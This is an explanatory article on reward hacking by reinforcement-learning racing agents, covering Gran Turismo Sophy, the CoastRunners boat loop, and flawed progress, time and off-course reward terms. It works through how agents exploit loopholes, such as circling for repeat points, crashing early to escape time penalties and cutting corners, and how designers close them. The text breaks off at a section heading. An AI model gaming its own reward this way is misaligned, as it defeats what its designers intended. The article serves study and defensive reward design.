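# Reward hacking in competitive racing games with hand-weighted rewards

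## What a racing reward is and what counts as gaming it

Reward hacking occurs when an agent finds and uses loopholes in the reward it learns from. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Racing games suit this method because a simulator can supply tens of thousands of hours of driving. The aim of a race is harder to put into numbers than it looks, because a good driver has to be fast, stay on the track, pass opponents and avoid ramming them, and these aims conflict. Developers usually give each aim its own reward or penalty, multiply it by a weight they choose by hand, and add up the results. An agent can score well on that sum while racing badly or unfairly.

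### How an agent learns from reward

At every step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. In Gran Turismo, Sony's series of PlayStation driving simulators, the state can include the car's velocity, the load on each tyre, the shape of roughly the next six seconds of road and the positions of nearby cars. The action is a steering command plus one number for throttle or brake. The game then advances and the agent receives its reward, a single number that may be negative. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. Here it is a neural network, and training adjusts it towards actions that lead to more reward.

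The quantity that training tries to raise is the return, the total reward over time, with later reward usually counted for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, multiplies each reward once for every step it lies in the future. A car that brakes before a corner covers less distance now but leaves the corner faster, so the agent learns to brake only if γ is high enough for the discounted later gain to outweigh the immediate loss.

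Theorists describe a race with opponents as a Markov game, in which several agents act on one shared state and each has its own reward. Each agent's situation depends on the others' policies, and, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, those policies often change during training. A driver therefore has no single best policy, only a best response to a particular set of opponents. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest. In games where one player's gain need not be another's loss, finding one is computationally intractable in general, according to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

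Racing is a game of that kind. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) model a two-drone race this way in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*. They note that flying as fast as possible is not always the best way to win, because blocking, overtaking and avoiding collisions matter too. In car racing, a human may brake a fraction of a second early for a corner, and the car behind may hit the human's car and take the penalty. One player's poor choice then harms the other player, which does not happen in chess or Go.

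### The reward as a weighted sum

With n reward terms, the reward at each step is

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where each r is one reward term, such as metres of progress or a charge for a collision, and each w is its weight. The usual terms pay for progress, for gaining on or passing an opponent, and sometimes for winning. Others charge for elapsed time, leaving the track, touching a wall, sliding, erratic steering and hitting other cars. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) has a typical example for a car alone on the track: progress with a weight of 1, plus four more terms with weights of their own, among them charges for going off course and for hitting walls.

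Only the ratios between the weights affect which policy is best, since doubling every weight doubles every return and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The absolute size of the weights can still affect training, because very large penalties can make it unstable.

Recent racing agents still learn from this kind of sum. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) adds terms for collisions and overtaking, and the Gran Turismo 7 agents in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) learn from a linear combination of features, with one set for time trials and another for races. Pasumarti and colleagues drop the progress term and reward their drones mainly for passing gates and finishing laps ahead of the opponent, but they also add penalties for crashing and for abrupt commands, with sizes chosen by experiment.

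A goal for a racing agent can be hard to write as a reward formula even when people understand it easily. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, give the example of telling an agent to "win races while maintaining good sportsmanship". Most people know what this means and can recognise the behaviour. Reward design remains largely manual trial and error.

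### Gran Turismo Sophy

Much of the evidence on racing rewards comes from one system. Gran Turismo Sophy is an agent from Sony AI, Sony's research arm, which Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) described in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*. It takes ten decisions a second and uses a discount factor of 0.9896. Its reward is a "hand-tuned linear combination" of eight terms:

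- course progress
- off-course penalty
- wall penalty
- tyre-slip penalty
- passing bonus
- any-collision penalty
- rear-end penalty
- unsporting-collision penalty

No track used all eight. On the very fast Circuit de la Sarthe, for instance, the team left out the tyre-slip penalty and added the one for unsporting collisions.

Four copies of Sophy raced as a team against four of the world's best Gran Turismo drivers, over three races with points for finishing positions and double points for the last. The humans won 86–70 on 2 July 2021, and Sophy won the rematch 104–52 on 21 October. The rematch is weak evidence about the effect of the reward, because Sophy's developers had made only small changes to the rewards while also enlarging the network, improving the training regime and changing the mix of training opponents. Sophy still received two penalties for excessive contact at Sarthe in October,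 while the humans received one penalty and two warnings.

### The boat race

The best-known case of reward hacking comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent they trained on it. Players understand the goal as finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the others, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress round the course. The researchers included the game in a benchmark for racing agents on the assumption that its score would reflect the goal of finishing.

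The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and did not finish the course. Its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players. The score was also higher than a boat could reach by completing the course normally, so better training on the same score would not have led the agent back to the race.

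CoastRunners came with a built-in score, so nobody had weighted its terms to train an agent. The problem is still the same, because the designers used an easily measured quantity as a proxy for the one they cared about.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) lists the boat among about 60 examples of specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal statement of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The term is broader than reward hacking and also covers a student who copies homework to get the marks. Reward hacking is the version that arises when an agent trains on a reward, though many writers treat the two terms as synonyms. An exploit is the particular behaviour that raises the return while failing to do what the designer wanted. Some exploits lie outside the reward formula, so *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) separates agents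 that game a training signal from agents that break the intended constraints of their environment, for example through a bug in the simulator.

A formal definition came from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare a proxy reward, the one the agent trains on, with a true reward, which stands for what the designer wants. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π. The two rewards are hackable if some pair of policies A and B exists for which

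J_proxy(A) < J_proxy(B) and J_true(A) > J_true(B),

so that moving from A to B improves the score and worsens the race. The condition is very easy to meet. If the agent may choose among all policies, including those that act partly at random, every pair of rewards meets it except in trivial cases, where the two rewards rank all policies alike or one of them ranks all policies equal. Practically every hand-weighted racing reward is therefore hackable on paper, and the designer's real concern is whether training will get as far as policy B. That depends partly on the agent. In the four test environments of *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), more capable agents often reached a higher proxy reward and a lower true one, so a reward that gave no trouble with a weak driver may fail with a strong one.

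### A missing term, a bad measurement or a wrong weight

A reward can be at fault in three ways, and each needs a different repair.

A reward may be missing a term. Sophy's developers found that when progress was the main reward and passing earned nothing, an agent behind a fast enough opponent learned to follow it, earning reward for progress without risking a crash. They fixed this by adding a term that rewards passing.

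A reward may include a term that measures the wrong thing. Gran Turismo flags contact between cars, but the flag doesn't show who was to blame, whereas stewards, the human referees of a race, penalise drivers according to blame. A penalty based on the flag alone also falls on the innocent driver. Changing the weight of such a term doesn't make it more accurate.

A reward may also have the right terms but give one of them the wrong weight. When Wurman and colleagues simply raised the penalty for any collision at Sarthe, the agent became very timid.

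An omission or a wrong weight can be harmless until it is large enough to reverse a choice. Skalse and colleagues give a small example in which a robot earns points for cleaning an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each room is truly worth 1 point and the proxy leaves out the kitchen, the robot never prefers a worse result to a better one. If the proxy also leaves out the bedroom, the robot prefers a clean attic (1 point by the proxy, 1 in truth) to a clean bedroom and kitchen (0 by the proxy, 2 in truth). Similarly, a proxy that values all three rooms at 1 is safe when their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen's true value is 3 instead, the proxy fails because it still ranks the attic and bedroom together (truly worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

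A flawed reward can fit more than one category. The CoastRunners score could be described as lacking a term for finishing or as measuring progress badly by counting targets. Either adding the term or changing the measure might have worked.

### Exploits, new tactics and plain mistakes

An agent can behave oddly without exploiting its reward. Sophy took some corners on lines that expert drivers had not considered. Igor Fraga, a former champion who raced against its lap times, said that it entered a corner faster and still left it at least as fast. Emily Jones, another test driver, decided that she should copy its approach to one corner. Such a line raises the return and also gives the designer what they wanted, a faster lap within the rules.

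The same learning process produces both new racing lines and exploits, and Krakovna and colleagues place the two on a spectrum, with no objective way to tell them apart. The judgement has to come from outside the reward. In racing, people can make that judgement, though their rulings are subjective and depend on context.

Lack of skill is a third possibility. Sophy tended to pass at the first opportunity on a straight, sometimes leaving the opponent enough road to use its slipstream, the pocket of reduced air resistance behind a car, and pass back. It also fought to overtake opponents who were about to serve a penalty instead of waiting for them to slow down. Wurman and colleagues list both habits as strategic weaknesses. The passing bonus subtracts as much for losing ground as it adds for gaining it, so apart from the effect of discounting, the agent had little to gain from a pass that the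 opponent then reversed.

One way to identify gaming is to compare the agent with a reference driver. Under the definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a policy is reward hacking if it is optimised for the proxy reward but does worse on the true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving. That test alone would also flag an agent that has not yet learned to drive, so it is more useful alongside the agent's proxy return. If the agent drives badly and its return is low, it probably needs more or better training. If it drives badly but its return is above the reference driver's, it has found an exploit, and more training on the same reward is likely to entrench it.

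### A toy race for the arithmetic

Many disputes about a racing reward depend on which of two behaviours earns more, and a very simple race is enough to work that out. In this example, a car laps a 2,000 m track at a steady 40 m/s, makes ten decisions a second and earns one point per metre of progress. It therefore earns 4 points per decision, 40 per second and 2,000 per 50-second lap.

With a discount factor of 0.99 per decision, and the first reward counted in full, the return from racing on steadily is

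4 + 4 × 0.99 + 4 × 0.99² + … = 4 / (1 − 0.99) = 400 points.

The discounted total of 400 points equals ten seconds of undiscounted racing, a rough measure of how far ahead such an agent looks. Sophy's discount factor of 0.9896 gives about 9.6 seconds. A reward ten seconds away keeps 37 percent of its value and one a full lap away keeps 0.7 percent, so a prize of 1,000 points at the end of the lap is worth less than 7 points at the start. An agent that stands still for one second loses about 38 points, because all 400 points arrive ten decisions later.

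The lagoon exploit is possible here too if three targets sit off the racing line, in a loop that a car can circle in ten seconds, and reappear each time round. A full circle brings no net progress, so the car earns only the target points, whereas ten seconds of racing earns 400 points. Leaving discounting aside, the break-even weight, at which the exploit and the intended behaviour earn the same return, is 400 / 3, or about 133 points a target. Above that weight, an agent that learns well enough will circle instead of racing.

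## Rewarding progress and time

A racing driver wants the shortest lap time, but lap time is a poor reward to learn from. In the toy race it arrives only once every 500 decisions and doesn't show which of them lost time. Researchers call such rewards sparse, and they call rewards that arrive at nearly every step dense. Brunnbauer, Berducci and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Imagination Facilitates Zero-Shot Transfer in Autonomous Racing*, trained a model race car and at first rewarded it only for finishing. They refined the reward in stages until they were rewarding progress at every step.

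### Measuring progress along the centreline

The same substitution produced the first agent to beat the best human lap times in Gran Turismo. Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a change in lap time is hard to attribute to particular actions, and rewarded course progress instead. At each step their program finds the point on the track's centreline closest to the car and reads off that point's distance l from the start. The reward is the change since the last step:

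r = l′ − l

where l′ is the new distance and l the old one. A car that moves from 812 m to 816 m earns 4 points. Brunnbauer and colleagues look the position up in a map instead, which stores a progress value for every 5 cm square of track.

Projection onto the centreline rewards a car for taking the inside of a bend rather than keeping to the middle of the road. The inside line is shorter than the centreline, so a car there earns more than one metre of progress for each metre it drives. If the centreline has a radius of 50 m, a car 5 m inside it at 20 m/s earns 20 × 50 / 45, or about 22 points a second. Fuchs and colleagues trained an agent without human demonstrations or a planned path, and it learned to enter corners wide, cut to the inside and run wide again, as good human drivers do. It beat the fastest recorded human lap in all three combinations of car and track, by 0.04 to 0.62 seconds.

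Evans, Engelbrecht and Jordaan (2021), in *Reward Signal Design for Autonomous Racing*, measured how rewarding progress affects lap time. Their agents drove a simulated one-tenth-scale car and received 1 point for finishing a lap and −1 for crashing. With no other reward, the agent took 10.7 seconds to lap an empty track. With a reward for progress along the centreline, worth half a point over the whole lap, it took 8.5 seconds. Evans and colleagues expected to do better by measuring progress along the path of least curvature, which is closer to a racing line, but that agent was about a second slower than the centreline one. The comparison covers one track, and the neural network only corrected the steering of a path-following program that lapped in 7.2 seconds on its own. The results are more useful for ranking the rewards than for judging how fast such agents can be.

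Progress and lap time are still different quantities. A completed lap of the toy race earns 2,000 points whether it takes 50 seconds or 100, so the undiscounted sum over a lap does not depend on speed. If training runs have a fixed length (100 seconds for Fuchs and colleagues), a faster car earns more because it covers more metres in each run. Discounting has a similar effect, since halving the toy car's speed halves its discounted return from 400 points to 200.

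According to Fuchs and colleagues, maximising progress closely approximates minimising lap time if the discount factor is high enough. They used 0.98 for one car and 0.982 for the other, at ten decisions a second, so the agent looks only about five seconds ahead. This short horizon weakens the reason to brake. As a result, agents trained without an extra penalty for touching walls scraped along them instead of braking for sharp curves. A higher discount factor would have given more weight to the exit of the corner but made the learning signal noisier.

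Measuring progress along the centreline can go wrong in two ways. Where a track doubles back on itself, a car that cuts across the grass can jump hundreds of metres along the centreline, which is one reason Gran Turismo Sophy earns no progress while it is off course. At the start line, the position drops from 2,000 m to zero, so a program that only subtracts the old position from the new one would take 1,996 points from the toy car for moving from 1,998 m to 2 m, and give it the same amount for reversing over the line. Adding a lap length to the position at each forward crossing and subtracting one at each backward crossing fixes this.

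### Why going back and forth earns nothing

Add up the progress rewards over a stretch of driving and nearly everything cancels:

(l₁ − l₀) + (l₂ − l₁) + … + (l_T − l_T₋₁) = l_T − l₀

When the rewards are added up, each position in between is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last positions count. Before discounting, a car that ends where it began has therefore earned nothing, unless it has gone all the way round the circuit. A full lap earns 2,000 points, or loses 2,000 if the car goes the wrong way. Safety-Gymnasium's *Race* tasks use the same method for a robot that has to reach a goal. The robot loses as much reward for moving away from the goal as it earns for moving the same distance closer.

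The rewards cancel only if driving a metre backwards loses as many points as driving a metre forwards earns, and small changes to the formula can prevent this. The table gives the points per second that a car would earn at a constant 40 m/s, ignoring discounting and the time it needs to turn round. "Shuttling" means driving up and down one straight, and "circling" means driving in circles on a wide, straight piece of track.

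| Reward | Racing | Shuttling | Circling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed progress | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Forward progress only | 40 | 20 | 13 |
| Absolute value of progress | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| Speed in any direction | 40 | 40 | 40 |

No entry exceeds 40, so a car that can race at full speed gains nothing by shuttling or circling. These tactics can earn more than racing when the road ahead is slow or dangerous. Suppose a weak agent always crashes at a corner 200 m ahead, ending the run. Driving on earns it 200 points. If only forward progress counts, shuttling on the straight earns more than that after ten seconds, and the total keeps rising. An agent that can get round the corner has no such reason to stay. The exploit therefore benefits weak agents most, and more training may remove it if the agent still tries the corner often enough to learn it.

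An agent rewarded only for forward movement can collect reward by going in circles. In the classic observed case, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, 1998). In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 m around the starting point, collecting reward on the half of each circle that approached the goal and losing nothing on the other half. Large circles are also physically stable on a bicycle, which made them easier to ride than the intended route.

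**Speed in any direction.** A reward based only on speed gives a car as much for circling a car park as for driving a lap, and more if the track's corners force the car to slow down. Evans and colleagues avoided this in another of their rewards by multiplying speed by the cosine of the angle between the car's heading and the track, which makes the product negative when the car drives the wrong way. MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* describes a driving simulator that likewise rewards movement along the lane.

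Rewarding speed along the track is nearly the same as rewarding centreline progress, but it counts metres driven, so the outside of a bend earns more than the inside. A car that drives forward round the outside of a 90-degree bend and returns along a line 10 m further in gains 10 × π/2, or about 16 points, each time. With a centreline radius of 50 m, that loop is about 177 m long, and ordinary racing over the same distance would earn more than ten times as much. The exploit matters little in practice, though a wide line through a corner also earns slightly more per lap than a tight one.

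**Repeatable checkpoint rewards.** Some designers divide the track with gates and award points for each gate the car crosses. In the toy race, a gate every 100 m worth 100 points gives the usual 2,000 points a lap. But if a gate awards points on every forward crossing, the car can cross it, back up and cross it again. Racing earns 100 points in 2.5 seconds, so even an expert driver would score more by repeating this manoeuvre if it takes less time than that. The reappearing targets in CoastRunners created a loophole of this kind, and the agent found it. Awarding points for each gate once per lap, and only in the right order, closes the loophole.

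### An absolute value in a published reward

The remaining row of the table matches a formula in print. Shrestha, Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Sense, Imagine, Act*, trained agents to race model cars from laser scans and camera images. They give the progress reward as

r = 100 × |p′ − p|

where p is the car's position as a fraction of a lap. Taken literally, the formula pays 100 points for a lap in either direction.

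The absolute value bars may just be loose notation. Shrestha and colleagues took the reward from Brunnbauer and colleagues, whose equation sets the absolute value equal to the plain difference, though the two are equal only when the car moves forward. So the printed formula doesn't show what the training program computed when a car moved backwards.

The 2023 paper does not discuss reversing either, but its set-up makes reversing hard. The motor command ranges from 0.005 to 1, so the agent cannot drive backwards, and a collision ends the run. The agent could still, in principle, turn round on a wide stretch and drive the wrong way.

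This exploit is deduced from the reward formula. Shrestha and colleagues do not report it, and their head-to-head results show no sign of it. Driving back and forth would have raised the reward above 100 times the progress made, but all four learned agents had a mean reward below 100 times their mean progress. The best completed every lap with a mean reward of 87, and the weakest covered 60 percent of a lap on average with a mean reward of 42. However, the reward also included penalties for collisions and abrupt steering, which could hide a small excess.

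The danger is greater for someone who copies the formula into a simulator with a reverse gear. In *racecar gym*, a public racing environment by axelbr, the 2021 paper's first author, a negative throttle command accelerates the car backwards. The environment also uses checkpoints to keep cars going clockwise and flags any car going the wrong way. Deleting the absolute-value bars from the formula is a simpler protection. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues ran eight sanity checks on driving rewards from earlier research and found near-universal flaws.

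### Potential-based shaping

Designers often add a reward for progress to help an agent learn some other objective, such as winning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when such an addition is safe. Their method starts from a potential Φ, which can be any score of the state, and adds this reward for moving from state s to state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

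This is potential-based shaping. It leaves the best policies unchanged, and the proof is the cancelling sum again, adjusted for discounting. Over the first two steps the added reward comes to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

because γΦ(s₁) appears once with each sign. After T steps the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is bounded, the first part shrinks towards zero as T grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). That amount depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return shifts by the same constant, so their ranking stays as it was.

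If a race ends at step T, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) doesn't vanish, so the agent earns reward for where it stopped, even if it stopped by crashing. Setting the potential of every final state to zero removes this term.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that an added reward without this form changes the best policy for some environment and some original reward. The addition may still be harmless on a particular track, but the designer has to show that separately. For the bicycle, a suitable potential would be the negative of the distance to the goal, so that riding away loses roughly the reward gained by riding closer.

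Plain course progress looks like shaping with the centreline distance l as the potential, but the two differ when rewards are discounted. Shaping gives γl′ − l, while plain progress gives l′ − l. Plain progress therefore gives (1 − γ)l′ more at each step, an amount proportional to how far the car has come. At 1,000 m in the toy race, the extra reward is 10 points per decision.

A designer who uses progress as the main reward needs this extra reward. Shaping is meant only to speed up learning of some other reward, so by itself it gives every policy the same return, including one that stays parked. Plain progress favors fast driving over slow driving because it departs from the shaping formula, which is also why the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to it.

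Discounting also stops the gains and losses in a loop from cancelling exactly. A car that drives forward for one second and back for one second gains about 38.2 points but loses only 34.6, because the later loss is discounted more. If we ignore the time needed to change direction, a car that repeats this forever collects about 20 points, compared with 400 for racing and none for parking. An agent that has learned to avoid the next corner would therefore do slightly better by rocking back and forth than by standing still. Fuchs and colleagues did see agents brake fully and stand still when a fixed penalty for touching walls was too strong, but they do not report any rocking.

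The formula γl′ − l is the safe choice when the real objective is a reward for winning or a measured lap time, and progress only guides learning. If progress is itself the objective, l′ − l is the right formula, with a discount factor high enough to make braking worthwhile.

### Charging for time

A fixed penalty at every decision also turns lap time directly into a dense reward. At 1 point per decision, a 50-second lap of the toy race loses 500 points and a 45-second lap loses 450. Before discounting, this penalty ranks completed laps exactly by their times, which a progress reward doesn't do.

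The difficulty lies with laps that the agent doesn't complete. If a crash ends the run, it also ends the charges. An agent that drives into the wall at its first decision pays only the crash penalty, so crashing at once beats finishing a lap whenever that penalty is below 500 points. With a discount factor of 0.99, the cost of the whole lap is only

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁴⁹⁹ = (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 99 points

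and the break-even penalty falls to about 99.

These figures assume that the agent can finish. A beginner may be unable to last more than 20 seconds without crashing. Before discounting, crashing immediately saves that beginner 200 points in time penalties, however large the crash penalty is, because it receives the crash penalty either way. With discounting, a later crash penalty counts for less, so postponing the crash gives a higher return once the crash penalty exceeds 100 points.

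Without discounting, a finishing bonus of 500 points would cancel the lap's total time penalty, but with a discount factor of 0.99, the bonus is worth only about 3 points at the start of the lap.

Adding a progress reward to the time penalty makes the net reward positive when the car is fast enough. At 40 m/s, the toy car gains 4 points for progress and loses 1 for time at each decision, so a crash forfeits about 300 discounted points of future reward, even without a crash penalty. Below 10 m/s the net reward is still negative, so a slow beginner again has a reason to crash. The designer can avoid this by making the time weight small enough for a beginner to earn a positive net reward, or by leaving out the time penalty, since discounted progress already favours speed.

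Software documentation and user forums contain warnings about the same incentive. Farama, a foundation that maintains open-source training environments, forbids negative rewards in its highway-env driving tasks because they may lead an agent to prefer ending a run early by colliding. In the Unity forum thread *agents random behavior*, a user discusses a driving agent that gains reward for moving towards a waypoint, loses reward for moving away, and loses 0.25 points for falling off. The user suggests that the agent may lose fewer points by falling off than by staying on the course. Nobody in the thread tested this explanation, so it is plausible but unconfirmed.

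Shifting all rewards upwards until they are positive can cause another problem in a task that can end. The agent receives the added constant for every step it stays in the run, so if the constant is large compared with the progress reward, the agent may do well by driving slowly and safely without trying to race. This problem doesn't arise in a task that never ends, because the constant raises all returns equally and doesn't change which policy is best.

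Crashes that look like exploits can have other causes. On a personal blog, choeyunbeom describes an agent in the racing simulator TORCS that kept crashing about 2,400 m into the track and finished only 37 of 4,349 runs. choeyunbeom's hypothesis is that about 2,000 points of speed reward outweighed a flat crash penalty of 500. But the agent has already earned those 2,000 points when it reaches the corner. Its incentive to brake depends on whether the speed reward it would give up by braking is smaller than the penalty plus all the reward it would lose after a crash. Lack of skill could explain the crashes just as well.

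A bonus for a fast pace can fail if the code measures pace incorrectly. A user of AWS DeepRacer, Amazon's service for training model race cars, wanted to give the car 10 points every 50 steps if it was ahead of schedule. In the thread *updated reward function to speed up but not working as expected*, someone replied that the code compared progress on a scale of 0 to 100 with elapsed time on a scale of 0 to 1, so the car probably received the bonus at almost any pace. The same person noted that a discount factor of 0.9 limits the car's planning to about ten steps ahead. At that discount, a 10-point bonus 50 steps away is worth about 0.05 points, so correcting the scales alone might have changed very little.

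### The fixed step cost in Gran Turismo

Wurman and colleagues, who developed Sophy, also tried a time penalty. Their chart comparing several versions of the time-trial reward on the Lago Maggiore track includes one labelled "Fixed step cost", but neither the caption nor the article's text discusses how it performed.

The first draft of the *Nature* article said that an agent trained to minimise a constant step cost "did not learn to complete the track", according to a referee's quotation in the journal's *Peer Review File*. The referee observed that the alternative, a progress reward with an off-course penalty, was fairly standard too. The developers replied that they had rewritten the section, and the sentence doesn't appear in the published version. They also raised the number of training runs per version from three to five after a separate complaint that three were too few.

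This is evidence that a step cost failed in one demanding simulator, but it doesn't show why, or that the agent crashed early. The explanation depends on how runs ended, which the article doesn't describe for the step-cost version. The published pseudocode for collecting Sophy's training data treats driving as a continuing task and never marks a step as final. If the step-cost version used the same procedure, a crash could not have stopped the penalties. Every policy would have received the same total penalty, about 96 points at 1 point per decision with Sophy's discount factor, so the agent could not have learned anything from the step cost. Any preference between policies would have come from other reward terms, such as the off-course penalty, which a parked car also avoids.

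A time penalty must stop when the car finishes but continue after a crash, unless the crash penalty is large enough to outweigh the time penalty that crashing avoids. A reward for progress along the centreline needs neither safeguard, and later Gran Turismo agents have kept it. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* reuses Sophy's racing reward alongside a time-trial reward, and its agent consistently finished first against 19 of the game's built-in drivers, even when it started last. The racing reward also includes a term for passing other cars, so that the agent doesn't just follow a fast one.

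## Track limits, lane-keeping and smooth steering

A car can raise its progress reward by leaving the road to cut a corner, or by leaning on a wall to turn without braking. Weaving along a straight barely lowers the reward. A toy car that points 5 degrees to one side and then 5 degrees to the other loses only 0.4 percent of its progress, or 0.15 points a second. Designers use separate reward terms to discourage these behaviors.

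| Behaviour | What rewards it | What is meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting a corner | Progress, plus the time saved | Off-course penalty, no progress reward off the track |
| Turning against a wall | Progress kept up by not braking | Wall penalty |
| Weaving to stay near a line | A reward for closeness to the line | Steering penalty |
| Weaving to block a follower | Rewards for staying ahead | Limit on lane changes |

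### What a cut corner is worth

Suppose the toy track has a 100 m hairpin whose two legs lie 40 m apart. Following the road takes 4 seconds, and driving straight across the infield at 40 m/s takes 1 second. Either way, the car advances 100 m along the centreline and earns 100 points, but the shortcut saves 3 seconds, in which the car earns another 120 points on the road after the hairpin.

One obvious fix is to withhold the progress reward while the car is off the track. A car that cuts the hairpin then loses the 100 points for the hairpin but keeps the 120 points for the time saved, so it is still 20 points ahead. Discounting shrinks that lead to about 11 points. Without discounting, the designer must also add a penalty of more than 20 points, or 0.5 points for each of the 40 m driven off the track. If the car still earns the progress reward off the track, the penalty must exceed 120 points,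 or 3 points a metre.

Wurman and colleagues used both measures for Gran Turismo Sophy. Sophy earned no progress off course, and on two of its three tracks it also received

R = −(o′ − o) × v²

where o is the total time the car has spent off course, o′ is the same total one step later and v is the speed in km/h. They squared the speed to discourage cuts that gain a lot of ground. The next table gives the size of the charge, before weighting, for crossing the 40 m infield at three speeds.

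| Charge based on | 20 m/s | 40 m/s | 80 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time off course | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Time × speed | 144 | 144 | 144 |
| Time × speed squared | 10,368 | 20,736 | 41,472 |

If the penalty depends only on time spent off the track, doubling the car's speed halves the penalty for the same cut, so fast cuts are penalised lightly. Multiplying the penalty by speed makes it constant per metre off the track. Multiplying by speed squared instead makes the penalty per metre increase with speed.

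At Sarthe, where the car could exceed 300 km/h and corners were particularly easy to cut, squared speeds would have produced enormous penalties, so the team used time × speed instead. They doubled the penalty in the difficult first and final chicanes (tight sequences of opposite bends) and switched off the passing bonus in both so that Sophy could not earn it by cutting. Even on the other tracks, the squared term could destabilise the network that predicts future reward, so they capped the size of the network's updates.

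Removing the off-course penalty did not make Sophy faster. In time trials at Lago Maggiore, averaged over five training runs, the lap time with the full reward was 114.47 seconds, and 98 percent of laps stayed inside the track limits. Without the penalty, the lap time rose to 115.07 seconds and the share of clean laps fell to 90 percent. If cutting the track had saved time there, the lap time should have fallen. Perhaps the penalty helped the agent learn where the usable road ends, but Wurman and colleagues offer no explanation. They also do not say whether the agent still got no reward for progress made off course in this test, which would have removed most of the gain from cutting.

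The paper reports no such comparison for Sarthe. In the October race there, Sophy and the human drivers all received several small penalties for exceeding the track limits, particularly in the final chicane, where Sophy had trained with the doubled off-course penalty.

### Where the track ends

Gran Turismo counts a car as off course when three or more tyres are out of bounds. Sophy's developers relied on the game's off-course check because some kerbs and tarmac beyond the painted edge are legal. An agent trained on this rule can put two tyres over the limit without being penalised.

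Later work on the same games defines off-track driving differently. Ma and colleagues describe a Sophy baseline whose penalty depends on the longest time any one tyre was off course. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* counts an off-track instance as soon as one tyre leaves the track. A lap that is clean under the three-tyre rule can contain several violations under the one-tyre rule, so the counts are not comparable. A designer's safest choice is the rule that will be enforced in the race.

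*A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* keeps the three-tyre rule. Its "shortcut penalty", meant to stop the agent from illegally cutting corners, multiplies time off course by speed, with a weight of 10. With time in seconds and speed in metres per second, that is 10 points for every metre driven off course, well above the 3 points a metre needed in the toy hairpin. Even with this penalty, the agent drove closer to the track limits than the fastest human in one chicane at Monza, slowed down far less and gained 0.24 seconds.

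Some designers end the run when the car leaves the track. *Self driving algorithm for an active four wheel drive racecar* (2025) does this and adds a penalty. In the toy race, ending the run forfeits about 400 discounted points, much more than cutting the hairpin can gain. But the agent then gets no practice returning to the road. The vision-based Gran Turismo agent got that practice because some of its training runs began just off the course.

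### Going backwards off the track

Withholding progress rewards off course creates a new loophole, because a car can then go back without losing the points it gains by going forward again. Suppose the toy car leaves the track, goes back 100 m on the grass, rejoins and drives the same 100 m again. It loses nothing on the way back, since the rule withholds losses as well as gains, and earns 100 points on the way forward. It can repeat this forever. At 10 m/s backwards and 40 m/s forwards, each round takes 12.5 seconds and earns 8 points a second, compared with 40 for racing. An agent would therefore benefit from the loop only if it could not get past the next corner.

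This exploit is inferred from the formula. Wurman and colleagues report nothing like it, and Sophy also had the off-course penalty. Such a penalty can still be too small to prevent the exploit. Every metre driven backwards on the grass lets the car earn one metre of progress again, so the penalty has to reach 1 point a metre, twice what stops the hairpin cut. Squaring the speed makes this harder, because the car can go back slowly. A penalty that deducts 0.5 points a metre at 40 m/s deducts only 0.125 at 10 m/s.

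A simpler fix is to withhold only the gains, so that a car off the track earns nothing for going forward but still loses points for going back. The program must also measure progress from the car's last position, even if that was on the grass. If it measures from the last position on the road, the car that cuts the hairpin receives all 100 points for it in the step when it rejoins the track.

*Self-Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Superbike Racing in Simulation* (2026) also adjusts the sign of progress, multiplying the progress reward by −1 when the bike points more than 90 degrees away from the direction of the track. But the printed progress term is the new position minus the old one, which is already negative when the bike rides the wrong way. As written, the product is positive, and the bike earns points for riding the lap backwards. The multiplier works as intended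 only if the progress term is an unsigned distance. This is also a deduction, not an observed exploit.

### Using walls to turn

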